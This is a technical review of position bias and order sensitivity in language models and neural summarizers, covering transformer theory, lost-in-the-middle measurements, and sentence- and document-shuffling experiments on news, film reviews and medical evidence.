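Changing a document's layout changes a language model's input, even when a reader would notice no difference in meaning. The model processes line breaks, bullet marks and heading symbols as tokens, just as it does words. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, often assign different tokens to a word depending on whether it is capitalized or follows a space. "Funding" as a heading and "funding" in mid-sentence can therefore start out as different vectors. Added symbols also shift everything after them to later positions.

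Models may also treat layout as a sign of importance, though this is only a conjecture. In much of the text they learn from, headings mark main points, so a model could learn to give more weight to whatever follows one. A heading that an editor added only for looks might then lead the model to include a minor point in the summary.

The closest evidence comes from Chowdhury (2026). *Lost in the Middle at Birth* joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators, then measured how strongly each input token influenced the final token's vector, which the model uses to predict the next word. Influence jumped at the boundaries between documents in a trained 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model but not in an untrained copy, so the model must have learned to respond to breaks in content. Chowdhury suggests that formatting marks create similar effects, but this experiment inserted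 none.

### Where position bias comes from

Language models often use material at the beginning and end of a long input better than material in the middle, a pattern researchers call "lost in the middle". Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 traces it to the structure of the transformer, and a calculation with three tokens can show the idea.

In the simplest form of attention, each token gives equal weight to itself and all earlier tokens. If the input has three tokens, each contributes a third of the last token's vector after one layer. The second layer averages the three tokens' vectors again, but the first token now also makes up half of the second token's vector and a third of the last token's. Its share of the last token's vector therefore rises to 61 percent, and it keeps rising with each layer.

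Real transformers also have residual connections, which add a token's old vector to the result of attention. This helps the last token hold on to its own content. If each layer keeps half of the old vector and takes half from attention, the middle token ends up with the smallest share:

| Network | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only, 1 layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
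| Attention only, 2 layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Attention only, 3 layers | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| Attention and residual connections, 3 layers | 45% | 25% | 30% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version of the attention-only case. With a causal mask and limits on the size of the network's weights, the first token's share approaches 100 percent as the number of layers grows, whatever the text is about. This fits with attention sinks, the first few tokens that attract strong attention regardless of meaning, which *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) lists among the causes of position bias.

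Position information that favours nearby tokens works against this tendency. For an ALiBi-style penalty, Wu and colleagues calculate that a network with t layers draws most heavily on tokens at a distance of about

t / (eᵐ − 1)

With 24 layers and m = 0.1, the distance back is about 228 tokens. Doubling the slope reduces it to about 108 tokens, while doubling the number of layers instead doubles the original distance.

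Trained models don't concentrate all influence on the first token, a discrepancy that Wu and colleagues left as an open problem. Chowdhury and another group resolved it in 2026 by including residual connections. Chowdhury derived a formula for equal-weight attention and compared its predictions with an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model. The predicted and measured influence of each position had a rank correlation of 0.99, and removing RoPE hardly changed the pattern. The U-shape was thus present before training. Training didn't remove it, since the ratio of influence between the strongest and weakest positions rose from about 100 to about 1,000.

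In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) let the balance between attention and the residual connection vary from layer to layer. They proved that, under similar limits on the weights, later tokens keep some influence in an infinitely deep network only if the total contribution of attention across all layers is finite. Real networks have finitely many layers, so the group's measurements on ten trained models are more informative. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, their theory misplaced influence by an average of 9 percent of the text's length relative to the measurements, compared with 62 percent for the attention-only theory.

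Chowdhury calls this approach partially circular because the group took the balance between attention and residual connections from trained models. That is a fair objection to the claim that architecture alone causes the pattern, although the group didn't use the influence measurements to set the balance. Chowdhury's untrained network avoids the problem, but his comparison of untrained and trained networks covers only one small model.

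Training data probably contributes too. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item among eight. The U-shape appeared only when the right item was always first or last in training and the network had position information. When the right item's position was random during training, deeper networks favoured the beginning. These experiments show that a network can learn to prefer certain positions from its examples, as a summarizer might from news articles that open with the main facts. They don't show that biased data is necessary in a full transformer, because the theory behind them left out residual connections.

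The direction in which each component pulls in a large trained model is less settled. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 20 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question, and compared normal processing with a version in which the documents couldn't attend to one another. They concluded that causal attention tends to favour distant text and RoPE nearby text, but they present this as a hypothesis. Blocking attention between documents also removes information the model might need, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position. (They also built a method that removes document order during inference.)

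None of these proofs is about summaries. Chowdhury says that his influence measure is not a measure of retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to task performance for future work. In a summarization prompt, the first token usually belongs to the instructions, and the last belongs to the instructions or to the summary written so far. The two positions with the most influence in theory may therefore contain no source text. The theory still gives a reason to expect an advantage for early articles, but no estimate of how many sentences that advantage would add to the summary's coverage of them.

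The proofs also depend on information flowing only from earlier tokens to later ones. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026), for instance, excludes any quantity that is computed over the whole text and affects every position, because such a quantity would break the structure used to explain the preference for early tokens. This kind of theory therefore does not cover T5's two-way encoder.

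### How large position bias is in recent models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured position bias in eight models, from Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2. In one task, each model received 20 documents and a question that only one of the documents answered. The researchers placed that document first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last, used 500 questions per language, and subtracted the accuracy at the worst position from the accuracy at the best. These were the gaps in percentage points, without extended reasoning:

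| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most models still did best when the document was at the beginning or end, but the effect was much smaller than in earlier work, where GPT-3.5 lost more than 20 points when the document was in the middle. Some of the remaining effect may be noise, which inflates any gap between the best and worst positions. If one answer in 20 changed between any two positions for unrelated reasons, noise alone would produce an average gap of about 1.6 points on 500 questions. The English gaps of 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are not much larger.

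These gaps are differences in average accuracy, so they don't show whether individual answers stayed the same. They also don't carry over directly to summarization, because only one document matters in the task that produced them, while a summarizer has to divide limited space among documents that all matter. A model that can find a fact anywhere in its input may still give the first article more space in the summary, as Ma found with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

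The study's second task was multiple choice, with the correct answer always in the same place, and the gaps were often larger. Qwen3-1.7B had a gap of 15.3 points when it answered directly and 56.9 points when the prompt included five worked examples, so the prompt can create or amplify a preference. Asking the models to think step by step reduced most of the English gaps, such as DeepSeek-V4's, which fell from 8.1 to 1.5 points. But model size and reasoning instructions did not always help. With the same instruction, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

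*Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025), by contrast, found that position bias depended mainly on the model and only slightly on the language. It tested Llama and Qwen models in five languages, with 2,000 questions per language. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both findings may be right. Still, it is risky to assume that a model with little position bias in English also has little in other languages.

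Li and colleagues describe models with extended reasoning as "nearly immune to position bias". DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4 performed more evenly across the 20 documents when they reasoned at length before answering. To find out why, the researchers examined 65 questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 handled better with extended reasoning than without it. Without it, the model failed to reconcile contradictory documents in 38 percent of these cases and missed the most relevant document in 28 percent. Summarizing mixed reviews or medical trials also involves comparing contradictory sources, so extended reasoning might help there too, but the study did not test this.

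## Experiments that shuffle the sentences of news articles

Much of the early research on order in neural summarization used single news articles. Between 2016 and 2020, several groups shuffled the sentences of articles and measured how far the scores of extractive summarizers fell. Shuffling can change what an article means, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that a summarizer is unstable. But the experiments did show how much the summarizers of the time depended on sentence position.

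### The inverted pyramid and the lead-three baseline

News writers usually put the most newsworthy facts in the opening paragraphs and leave details and background for later, a structure called the inverted pyramid. To measure how closely articles follow it, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, asked people to mark the most important sentences in 100 articles from CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of about 300,000 online news articles that uses the writers' own highlights as reference summaries. Nearly 60 percent of the important material was in the first third of the article, about 25 percent in the second and 15 percent in the last.

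A program can exploit this pattern by copying the first three sentences of every article, a method called the lead-three baseline. On CNN/Daily Mail it scores 40.24 on ROUGE-1 (the studies in this section multiply ROUGE by 100). Kryściński and colleagues scored 13 neural summarizers on the same articles. The best reached 41.59, and five scored below the baseline.

In *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization*, Grenander, Dong and colleagues (2019) searched each article for the three sentences that best matched the human summary. These had an average ROUGE-1 of 56.53, which left plenty of room to improve on the baseline of copying the first three sentences. That baseline is hard to beat because it does so well on conventional reports. In a cricket report that Grenander and colleagues print, the first three sentences contain almost everything in the human summary. But an article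 about an Indiana pizzeria that closed after an online threat begins with rhetorical questions about standing up for one's beliefs, and copying those tells the reader nothing about the pizzeria. To beat the baseline, a summarizer has to choose later sentences from articles like this one and still choose the opening sentences where they summarize the article well.

Some text, including some news, lacks this lead bias. Jung, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Earlier Isn't Always Better*, compared nine collections of documents that come with human summaries. They identified the sentences in each document that best matched its summary, then checked how many of them simple rules, such as copying the opening, would find. In Newsroom, a collection of 1.3 million news articles, copying the opening found 37.8 percent of these sentences, copying from the middle 5.6 percent and from the end 4.4 percent.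 In XSum, where each news article has a one-sentence summary, the opening did hardly better than random sentences (8.7 percent against 8.4). The opening also had no special value in academic papers or meeting transcripts, and in film scripts the last sentences were more useful.

Neural summarizers trained on CNN/Daily Mail wrote summaries that closely resembled the openings of the articles. Kryściński and colleagues found that the output of 13 systems scored between 52 and 79 ROUGE-1 against the first three sentences of each article, but only about 40 against the human summaries. They concluded that the systems relied too heavily on the layout of news. Overlap alone can't prove this, because a system may choose opening sentences for their content. Jung and colleagues found that even LexRank, which ignores position unless a designer adds a bonus for it, wrote CNN/Daily Mail summaries that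 averaged 71 ROUGE against the openings, about the same as one of the neural extractors. Researchers therefore have to move the sentences to find out whether a system uses position itself.

### Shuffling the training articles

One option is to shuffle the sentences of every training article, train the summarizer on the result and test it on articles in their normal order. The summarizer then can't learn where important sentences usually appear. Comparing it with one trained on unshuffled articles gives a rough estimate of how much that knowledge helps.

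Nallapati, Zhou and Ma (2016), in *Classify or Select*, used this design to compare two recurrent networks, an older type that processes text one step at a time. Their Classifier accepts or rejects each sentence from the top of an article to the bottom, while their Selector can pick sentences in any order. Both score a sentence on its content, its position and its similarity to the whole article, and lower the score if it repeats sentences already chosen. The Classifier did better on unshuffled news articles. The researchers suspected that it benefited from the orderly structure of news stories. If so, shuffling the sentences in the training articles should hurt it more than the Selector.

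The Classifier and Selector networks were retrained on about 197,000 Daily Mail articles whose sentences had been shuffled. The ROUGE-1 of the deeper Classifier fell from 42.2 to 40.1, and that of the deeper Selector from 41.3 to 40.5. The shallower Classifier also lost more ROUGE-1 than the shallower Selector, but their ROUGE-L losses were almost equal (2.1 and 1.9 points). The evidence that shuffling hurt both designs is therefore stronger than the evidence that it hurt the Classifier more. All four networks scored about the same as the lead-three baseline, which scored 40.5 in this experiment.

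Nallapati and colleagues also compared the Selector's weights on position and on similarity to the article. After normal training, the position weight was 73 percent as large as the similarity weight. After training on shuffled articles, it was only 2 percent as large, because position no longer predicted anything in the training data.

Kedzie, McKeown and Daumé (2018), in *Content Selection in Deep Learning Models of Summarization*, extended the experiment to personal stories from Reddit, office meetings and medical papers. Their network had no explicit position feature, but it processed the sentences in sequence and could infer position from that. The scores below are ROUGE-2 recall, the percentage of word pairs in the human summary that also occur in the system's:

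| Collection | Copying the opening | Normal training | Shuffled training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail (news) | 24.4 | 25.6 | 21.7 | −3.9 |
| New York Times (news) | 32.3 | 35.7 | 25.6 | −10.1 |
| DUC (news) | 21.5 | 22.8 | 21.2 | −1.6 |
| Reddit stories | 10.9 | 13.6 | 13.5 | −0.1 |
| AMI meetings | 2.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | +0.5 |
| PubMed papers | 9.3 | 17.7 | 14.9 | −2.8 |

On all three news collections, the network trained on shuffled articles did worse than a program that copies the opening. The losses were larger where the lead bias was stronger. In the New York Times training data, only 11.4 percent of the sentences the network should have selected came from the second half of the article, compared with 28.3 percent in CNN/Daily Mail and 31 percent in DUC. DUC has only 516 training articles, though, so the network may not have learned much about position there in the first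 place.

After normal training, 58 percent of the sentences the network selected from CNN/Daily Mail articles were in the opening. Training on shuffled articles reduced this to 35.2 percent. When Kedzie and colleagues blanked out every noun in both training and testing, a similar network lost only 0.1 points on CNN/Daily Mail. They concluded that the networks were mostly learning to recognize the start of an article rather than its important content.

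### Shuffling only the test articles

The other design trains the summarizer on unshuffled articles and shuffles only the ones it is later given to summarize. This is closer to what happens when a user gives an existing system a text in an unusual order.

Liu, Shi and Chen (2020), in *Conditional Neural Generation using Sub-Aspect Functions for Extractive News Summarization*, shuffled the sentences of news articles given to BertEXT, a strong extractive summarizer built on a transformer. Its ROUGE-1 score on CNN/Daily Mail was 43.23 with the sentences in order and 36.78 after shuffling. They took the first figure from BertEXT's original paper and produced the second themselves, so a small part of the gap may be unrelated to sentence order.

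Grenander and colleagues combined both designs. They trained BanditSum, an extractive network that learns by trying to maximize ROUGE, on several versions of CNN/Daily Mail and tested each resulting network on all the versions. In one version they reversed the order of the sentences, and in another they put a sentence from an unrelated article at the top. These are the averages of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L:

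| Training articles | Tested on original | Tested on shuffled | Tested on reversed | Tested with unrelated first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (lead-three baseline) | 32.68 | 22.81 | 17.94 | 27.67 |
| Original | 33.85 | 26.18 | 20.71 | 31.71 |
| Shuffled | 30.88 | 29.70 | 29.79 | 29.97 |
| Reversed | 21.35 | 26.32 | 33.59 | 21.63 |

When trained on normal articles, BanditSum lost 7.67 points on shuffled ones. It still beat the 22.81 scored by copying the first three sentences of a shuffled article, which amounts to picking three at random, so it could still recognize some important sentences without the usual order. The network trained on shuffled articles had the steadiest scores, but it scored about three points lower on normal articles.

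The effect of shuffling may also depend on the summarizer's architecture. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2019) included a shuffling test in *Searching for Effective Neural Extractive Summarization*, a broader comparison of network designs. They concluded that success on CNN/Daily Mail depends heavily on learning sentence position, and that transformers are more robust than LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network.

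### A learned shortcut or lost information

A summarizer's score may fall after shuffling because the summarizer has learned to pick sentences by their position, or because shuffling destroys information that any summarizer would need. Either cause could explain the drop that Kedzie and colleagues treated as evidence of lead bias.

The BanditSum results allow a rough division of the 7.67 points lost to shuffling. The network trained on normal articles scored 33.85 on normal articles and 26.18 on shuffled ones, while the network trained on shuffled articles scored 29.70 on shuffled ones. Different training could therefore have avoided 3.52 points of the loss, and that part looks like a habit learned from normal articles that doesn't suit shuffled ones. The other 4.15 points reflect information that shuffling removes, including sentence position and the links between sentences.

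Grenander and colleagues attribute the drops mainly to missing position cues, not to lost coherence. The result for reversed articles supports this less than it seems to. A network trained and tested on reversed articles scored 33.59, nearly as much as one trained and tested on normal articles, although a reversed article makes little sense to a reader. But BanditSum processes the sentences in both directions, so reversing an article just swaps the two passes, and every sentence keeps its neighbours. The scores should therefore be similar even if the network relies heavily on context.

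The normally trained network provides better evidence. It scored 20.71 on reversed articles and 26.18 on shuffled ones. Shuffling separates neighbouring sentences while reversal keeps them together, so shuffling should have lowered the score more if lost context were the main problem. Reversal probably did more damage because it moves the opening to the end, where a network trained on news is least likely to select sentences. Adding an unrelated first sentence is an even cleaner test, because the article's own sentences stay in order. This lowered the network's score by 2.14 points and the lead-three baseline's by 5.01. The baseline's larger drop also shows that BanditSum was doing more than copying the opening sentences.

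The results from other kinds of text are mixed. Shuffled training made almost no difference to the Reddit scores, even though personal stories depend on the order of events at least as much as news does. This suggests that the network made little use of narrative context, though the test set had only 48 stories. On PubMed, shuffled training lowered the score by 2.8 points. This drop is harder to attribute to lead bias, because the opening of a medical paper makes a poor summary. Papers have their sections in a fairly standard order, so the network may have learned to favour some other position, such as the conclusions near the end. It may also have relied on context, which a network trained on shuffled articles couldn't learn to use.

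Relying on position is reasonable for most news articles, but it becomes a fault when the main points come later. Grenander and colleagues tested this without moving any sentences, by comparing the 100 test articles whose best sentences came earliest with the 100 whose best sentences came latest. BanditSum scored 43.10 on the early group, where the best possible selection scored 50.52. On the late group it scored 21.63, about half of the possible 42.21. This is stronger evidence of a harmful shortcut than any score on shuffled text, because these are real articles in their normal order.

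### Attempts to weaken lead bias

Grenander and colleagues tried two ways of making BanditSum less dependent on the opening of an article. The simpler one was to train on shuffled articles for two passes through the data and then on normal articles for two more. They hoped the network would learn to judge content before it learned about position, but this didn't work. ROUGE-1 stayed at 41.68, and the share of selected sentences that came from the first three rose slightly, from 69.9 to 70.8 percent. The network apparently relearned its bias toward the opening from the normal articles.

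Their other method gives the network a target for every sentence in the article. If r(sᵢ) is the average ROUGE of sentence i against the human summary, the target is:

P_R(i) = r(sᵢ) / Σⱼ r(sⱼ)

If an article's three sentences had values of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, their targets would be 50, 12.5 and 37.5 percent. An extra term in the training objective penalizes the network for scores that differ from these targets, so a useful sentence near the end receives some credit even if the network rarely selects it.

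This raised the average ROUGE by a small but statistically significant 0.15 points and lowered the share of selected sentences that came from the opening to 65.1 percent. The best possible selection takes only about 27 percent of its sentences from there, so most of the excess remained. On the 100 late articles, the score rose from 21.63 to 21.96. A cruder penalty, which only discourages overconfident predictions about any sentence, did slightly better on these articles (22.12) but worse on the early ones. Grenander and colleagues acknowledge that their improvements "only scratch the surface". They didn't report how the improved networks handled shuffled articles, so the effect on order sensitivity is unknown.

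Liu and colleagues instead built a summarizer with switches. They labelled the training summaries according to whether the selected sentences stood at the beginning, resembled the rest of the article ("importance") or differed from one another ("diversity"). After training, a user could turn each of these preferences on or off. ROUGE-1 changed as follows when the researchers shuffled the test articles:

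| System or setting | Original order | Shuffled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BertEXT | 43.23 | 36.78 | −6.45 |
| Position only | 40.21 | 30.34 | −9.87 |
| Diversity only | 39.18 | 36.59 | −2.59 |
| Importance only | 36.72 | 33.94 | −2.78 |

The settings without position lost much less when the sentences were shuffled, but they also scored lower on the unshuffled articles. The diversity setting scored no better than BertEXT on shuffled articles, so its score dropped less only because it was lower on unshuffled ones.

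That sacrifice looks smaller in human judgments. Five evaluators picked the best and worst of several summaries for each of 50 articles. They rated the setting that combined importance and diversity about the same as BertEXT, although that setting's ROUGE-1 was 5.6 points lower. A test with 50 articles can miss modest differences, but ROUGE may reward opening sentences more than readers do. If so, some of the points that summarizers lose after shuffling would matter little to readers. Kryściński and colleagues also found that ROUGE was a poor guide to quality on this collection. Across summaries from 13 systems, ROUGE-1 had a correlation of only 0.07 with human ratings of relevance.

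### What carries over to large language models

A preference for the opening, learned from news, can hurt a summarizer's performance on other material, and this finding seems the most likely to last. Without further training, BertEXT had a ROUGE-1 of 26.91 on meeting transcripts, while the importance setting of Liu and colleagues reached 34.81. Developers who train a summarizer on news and apply it to meetings or reports still face this problem.

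The sizes of the score drops don't carry over to prompted language models, because they were measured on small extractive networks that learned to summarize from one collection at a time. Outsiders also can't retrain a commercial model on shuffled text. They can only shuffle its input, so they can't repeat the comparison that separated learned habits from lost information in BanditSum.

Published tests of large language models on news articles with shuffled sentences are hard to find. Ma's experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved whole articles and left their sentences in order. *LaMSUM* (2024) describes a system that shuffles reports of harassment before a language model picks the most important ones, but it does this to counteract position bias rather than measure it. *The Order Effect* (2025) describes experiments that reordered the inputs of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Both models became less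 accurate at judging whether two sentences were paraphrases when the sentences swapped places. Longer inputs were more vulnerable to reordering in nearly all the experiments, which could matter for news articles, but the paraphrase task doesn't involve choosing what to include in a summary.

A shuffling test would also be harder to interpret with a language model than with an extractive system. After shuffling, an extractive system may choose poor sentences, but a language model may also misstate the events because it connects a pronoun with the wrong person. Adding an unrelated first sentence, as Grenander and colleagues did, would avoid this problem if the sentence contained no names or pronouns that a reader could connect with the article. A good summary would leave out the added sentence and otherwise stay the same.

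## Experiments that reorder sets of documents

Reordering whole documents avoids most of the problems of shuffling sentences. The two main studies of it seem to contradict each other. Giorgi and colleagues found that summarizers were insensitive to document order, while DeYoung and colleagues found that even the best ones were too sensitive to it.

Differences in systems and texts probably don't explain this. Both studies tested PEGASUS, PRIMERA and LED (a model built for long inputs), and both used medical reviews from the Cochrane Collaboration, an organization that summarizes clinical trials. The studies differ mainly in what they measured.

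### Average scores after reordering

Giorgi and colleagues studied what happens when a search engine collects the documents for a summarizer. The search engine might return irrelevant or duplicate documents, miss relevant ones, or deliver the right documents in an unusual order. The researchers simulated each problem separately on five collections. Multi-News and WCEP-10 contain news articles, Multi-XScience contains scientific abstracts, and MS² and Cochrane contain medical studies.

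To test order, they either shuffled the documents or sorted them by similarity to the human-written summary. Sorting this way requires knowing the answer in advance, but it imitates an excellent search engine that puts the most relevant documents first. The scores below are averages of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, multiplied by 100:

| Collection | Mean documents per set | Summarizer | Original order | Change after shuffling | Change after sorting |
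|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-News | 2.7 | PRIMERA | 31.66 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Multi-News | 2.7 | PEGASUS | 31.23 | −0.05 | +0.04 |
| WCEP-10 | 9.1 | PRIMERA | 35.50 | −0.86 | +0.11 |
| WCEP-10 | 9.1 | LSG-BART | 35.76 | −0.98 | −0.18 |
| Multi-XScience | 4.1 | PRIMERA | 18.31 | +0.07 | −0.04 |
| MS² | 17 | LED | 19.66 | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| Cochrane | 9 | LED | 17.39 | −0.41 | −0.32 |

Reordering changed the scores significantly only on WCEP-10. Shuffling lowered both summarizers' scores by almost a full point, about twice the average difference between systems in conference papers. The articles in WCEP-10 were already partly sorted by relevance, so models trained on them may have learned to give more weight to early articles. After shuffling, an article's position no longer indicates its relevance. Sorting the articles by similarity, which puts relevant ones first again, hardly changed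 the scores. Such a preference for early articles would resemble the lead bias of the news extractors, but for whole articles instead of sentences.

Cochrane has only 470 test cases, which may be too few to distinguish a drop of 0.41 from chance. On MS², the summarizer also receives the background section of the medical review, and copying that section scores within 0.2 points of the trained model. A summarizer that gets most of its score from the background section is unlikely to be affected much by the order of the studies.

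Multi-News provides better evidence, because its summarizers clearly used the documents. When a search engine supplied ten articles per summary, most of them irrelevant, PRIMERA lost 7.39 points. However, many sets in Multi-News probably contain just two articles, and shuffling two articles leaves them in the same order half the time. This reduces the average effect, but even if the changes in the table were doubled to compensate, they would still be close to zero.

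Duplicate documents also had little effect on average scores, even when the researchers duplicated more than 80 percent of a set. This is reassuring for news, where a second copy of an article adds no facts. The result is less informative about medical evidence, where a summarizer might count the same trial twice and reach a different conclusion.

As a further control, Giorgi and colleagues translated documents into Danish and back, which replaces some words and rephrases some sentences. This changed the scores much less than adding or removing documents did, although the translations were not always accurate. In an article about rhinos that died after a move to a reserve in Kenya, translation changed "saltier water" to "salt water" and the Ministry of Tourism and Wildlife to the Ministry of Tourism and Animal Health.

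The experiments left out prompted language models. The researchers did test GPT-3.5 with documents from the search engine, but they didn't reorder its input.

### A hundred orders of the same reviews

DeYoung and colleagues put each set of reviews or trials in 100 random orders and compared the resulting summaries of that set with one another. For the 932 films in the development set, this produced 93,200 summaries per system. GPT-4 summarized only 100 inputs, in ten orders each.

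For the films, the researchers estimated the sentiment of every summary and subtracted the average for that film. If order had no effect on a system, every difference would be zero. For the medical reviews, they used only those where a meta-analysis, a statistical calculation that pools the trials, had found a significant treatment effect. They recorded whether each summary reported a significant effect and calculated the entropy of the answers across orders.

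Most systems varied considerably on both tests. The researchers describe the spread of film sentiment as relatively wide and show it in histograms, but don't give a figure for each system. On the medical reviews, many systems' summaries reported a significant effect in some orders and none in others. Truncation is an unlikely cause because the researchers kept only medical reviews whose trials fit into 4,000 tokens, which all the models could accept.

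#### How accurate the measurements were

To measure sentiment, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on film-review excerpts that people had rated. They checked it on the human-written consensus statements, where its estimates correlated at 0.836 with the share of positive reviews. The mean squared error was 0.022, or a typical error of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that error may come from the statements, since a staff member's wording doesn't have to match the share exactly.

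Subtracting a film's average score removes errors that affect all its summaries equally, but not errors that depend on wording. Two of the summaries that the study prints for the comedy *You Don't Mess with the Zohan* say that a few laughs almost make up for the film's faults. The one that criticizes the tone and the jokes got a sentiment score of 0.243, while the one that criticizes the script got 0.288. Another two differ only in the stray words "The script" at the end of one, which lowered its score from 0.434 to 0.406. Differences of a few hundredths may therefore reflect wording alone. The researchers don't report a paraphrase check that would show how much of the spread this explains.

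The medical measurements are much weaker. They rely on RobotReviewer, a program that classifies whether a text reports a significant effect. Its classifications of the human-written summaries agreed with the meta-analysis in 68.6 percent of cases. A program that always answered "no" would do just as well, because 68.6 percent of the reviews in the development set report no significant effect.

RobotReviewer scored 0.577 on macro-averaged F1, which gives equal weight to both answers, while a program that always answers "no" would score about 0.41. It still makes many mistakes. In a review of ibuprofen for children with migraine, the human summary describes an apparent improvement based on low-quality evidence. RobotReviewer classified this as no significant difference, although the meta-analysis had found a significant difference. If a summarizer words its conclusion more cautiously for one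 document order than for another, the classifier may count that as a reversal. The medical entropies are therefore only rough evidence of how often conclusions changed.

#### The systems that varied less

DeYoung and colleagues found a smaller spread for QT, PlanSum and GPT-4. QT is stable by design, and the researchers ran it only on the film data. PlanSum, an older opinion summarizer, is also partly insensitive to order by design.

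PlanSum's medical summaries may also have been very stable across document orders because they tended to report no effect regardless of what the trials found. Their macro-averaged F1 was 0.414, almost exactly the score that giving the same answer every time would produce. PlanSum's film summaries were not much better, since their sentiment correlated at only 0.51 with the share of positive reviews.

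The paper is also inconsistent about which systems are less sensitive. The discussion of the order test lists QT, PlanSum and GPT-4, but the conclusion lists AceSum, QT and REFLECT, all designed to summarize several texts. Only QT is on both lists, so the ranking of the other systems is uncertain.

GPT-4's smaller spread is hard to compare with the other models' because it was tested on only ten orders per input. This matters little for the films, since using ten summaries instead of 100 shrinks the typical difference from the average by about 5 percent. It matters more for the medical conclusions. If 5 percent of all orders led GPT-4 to the opposite conclusion, a random sample of ten would include none of them 60 percent of the time, and the measured entropy would then be zero. GPT-4 also tended to open its medical summaries by stating directly whether the treatment worked, which probably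 made them easier to classify consistently.

#### Order effects and run-to-run variation

The study did not repeat runs on unchanged input, so it did not measure run-to-run variation. This is a minor problem for the trained abstractive models because they used beam search, which kept the five most probable partial summaries at each step and extended them without random sampling. Apart from small rounding effects, the same input should give the same summary, so nearly all the variation in those summaries must come from order. As with temperature zero, however, some of it may reflect near ties, where a tiny change in probabilities can change the output.

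The researchers don't state GPT-4's temperature for the order test, but they used 0.6 when they collected several candidate summaries in another experiment. Some of the spread in GPT-4's film results could be ordinary run-to-run variation, in which case the effect of order was even smaller than it appears.

### Why both findings can be right

Gains and losses on individual inputs can cancel out in an average. DeYoung and colleagues have direct evidence that individual scores change. They calculated how far each summary's ROUGE-1 score differed from the average for its film or medical review, and reordering affected these scores too. They didn't investigate this further, but it makes the two studies' results easier to combine. Reordering changed individual summaries in one study, while most averages barely changed in the other, which used much the same kind of score.

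ROUGE can also miss the changes that matter most. In the data of Giorgi and colleagues, Cochrane summaries average 69 words. Adding "no" before "significant effect" could reverse the conclusion of a summary of that length, but it would lower ROUGE-1 by less than 1 percent of its value if the human summary doesn't contain "no". A classifier that detects significant effects is designed to react to this change, although it will sometimes also react to harmless rewording.

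The source documents may have contributed too. News articles about the same event repeat its main facts, so a summarizer that relies on a different article can still mention most of them. Giorgi and colleagues found that removing the documents least similar to the human summary first did surprisingly little harm until more than about 60 percent were gone. Reviews contradict one another more often than news articles do, as do trials, so a summarizer that gives more weight to a different review or trial may reach a different conclusion.

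The result of Giorgi and colleagues is useful to someone building a search engine that supplies documents to a summarizer, because it suggests that sorting the documents will rarely raise average summary quality. The experiment of DeYoung and colleagues, despite its weak classifier, is more informative for a doctor who reads one summary of the trials and needs to know whether another order would have changed its conclusion.

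### Too little reaction to changes in the evidence

Variation across orders is more worrying because the summaries also tend to respond too weakly to the evidence itself. When DeYoung and colleagues removed positive or negative reviews from films with mixed reviews, the sentiment of the systems' summaries generally changed too little. Across films, the sentiment of human-written summaries rises about one for one with the sentiment of the reviews, but the systems' summaries changed less than that. Their sentiment tended to stay low or high until the mix of reviews had changed a great deal, instead of shifting gradually.

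GPT-4 did surprisingly badly on the altered sets of reviews. The sentiment of its summaries correlated at only 0.68 with the share of positive reviews, compared with 0.90 for the original films. The two figures come from different sets of films, so they aren't strictly comparable, but no other system's correlation fell by more than about 0.04.

One possible reason, which the researchers raise for the systems in general, is that the models had memorized the original summaries. GPT-4's prompt also included the film's title. If the model had already learned the film's reputation, it could have written a suitable verdict without relying much on the reviews. Removing half of them would then have had too little effect, and reordering them would also have mattered less. Some of GPT-4's apparent stability may therefore come from prior knowledge of the films, and it might not extend to reviews of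 a new product or an unpublished trial. Hiding the titles would be only a partial test, because the reviews themselves often reveal which film they describe.

The researchers also selected 139 medical reviews with conflicting trials and removed trials until the meta-analysis should have reached the opposite conclusion. Most systems were about as accurate as before, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 64 to 53 percent. The answers became noisier overall, and the researchers suspect that the models detected some uncertainty but failed to report that the finding had changed. This explanation is plausible, but the classifier is not good enough to establish it firmly.

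### Newer language models

The trained models in these studies date from 2022 or earlier, and few researchers have repeated the experiments with recent systems. Ma came closest by testing Gemini 2.5 Flash on news articles. Position explained between 4 and 7 percent of the variation in the BERTScore between summary and article, and only the article in first place had an advantage. Ma reports no repeated runs, but this matters less than it would for a measure of spread, because random variation makes summaries differ without systematically favouring the first article. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence of an average preference, but little evidence of how much any single summary changed.

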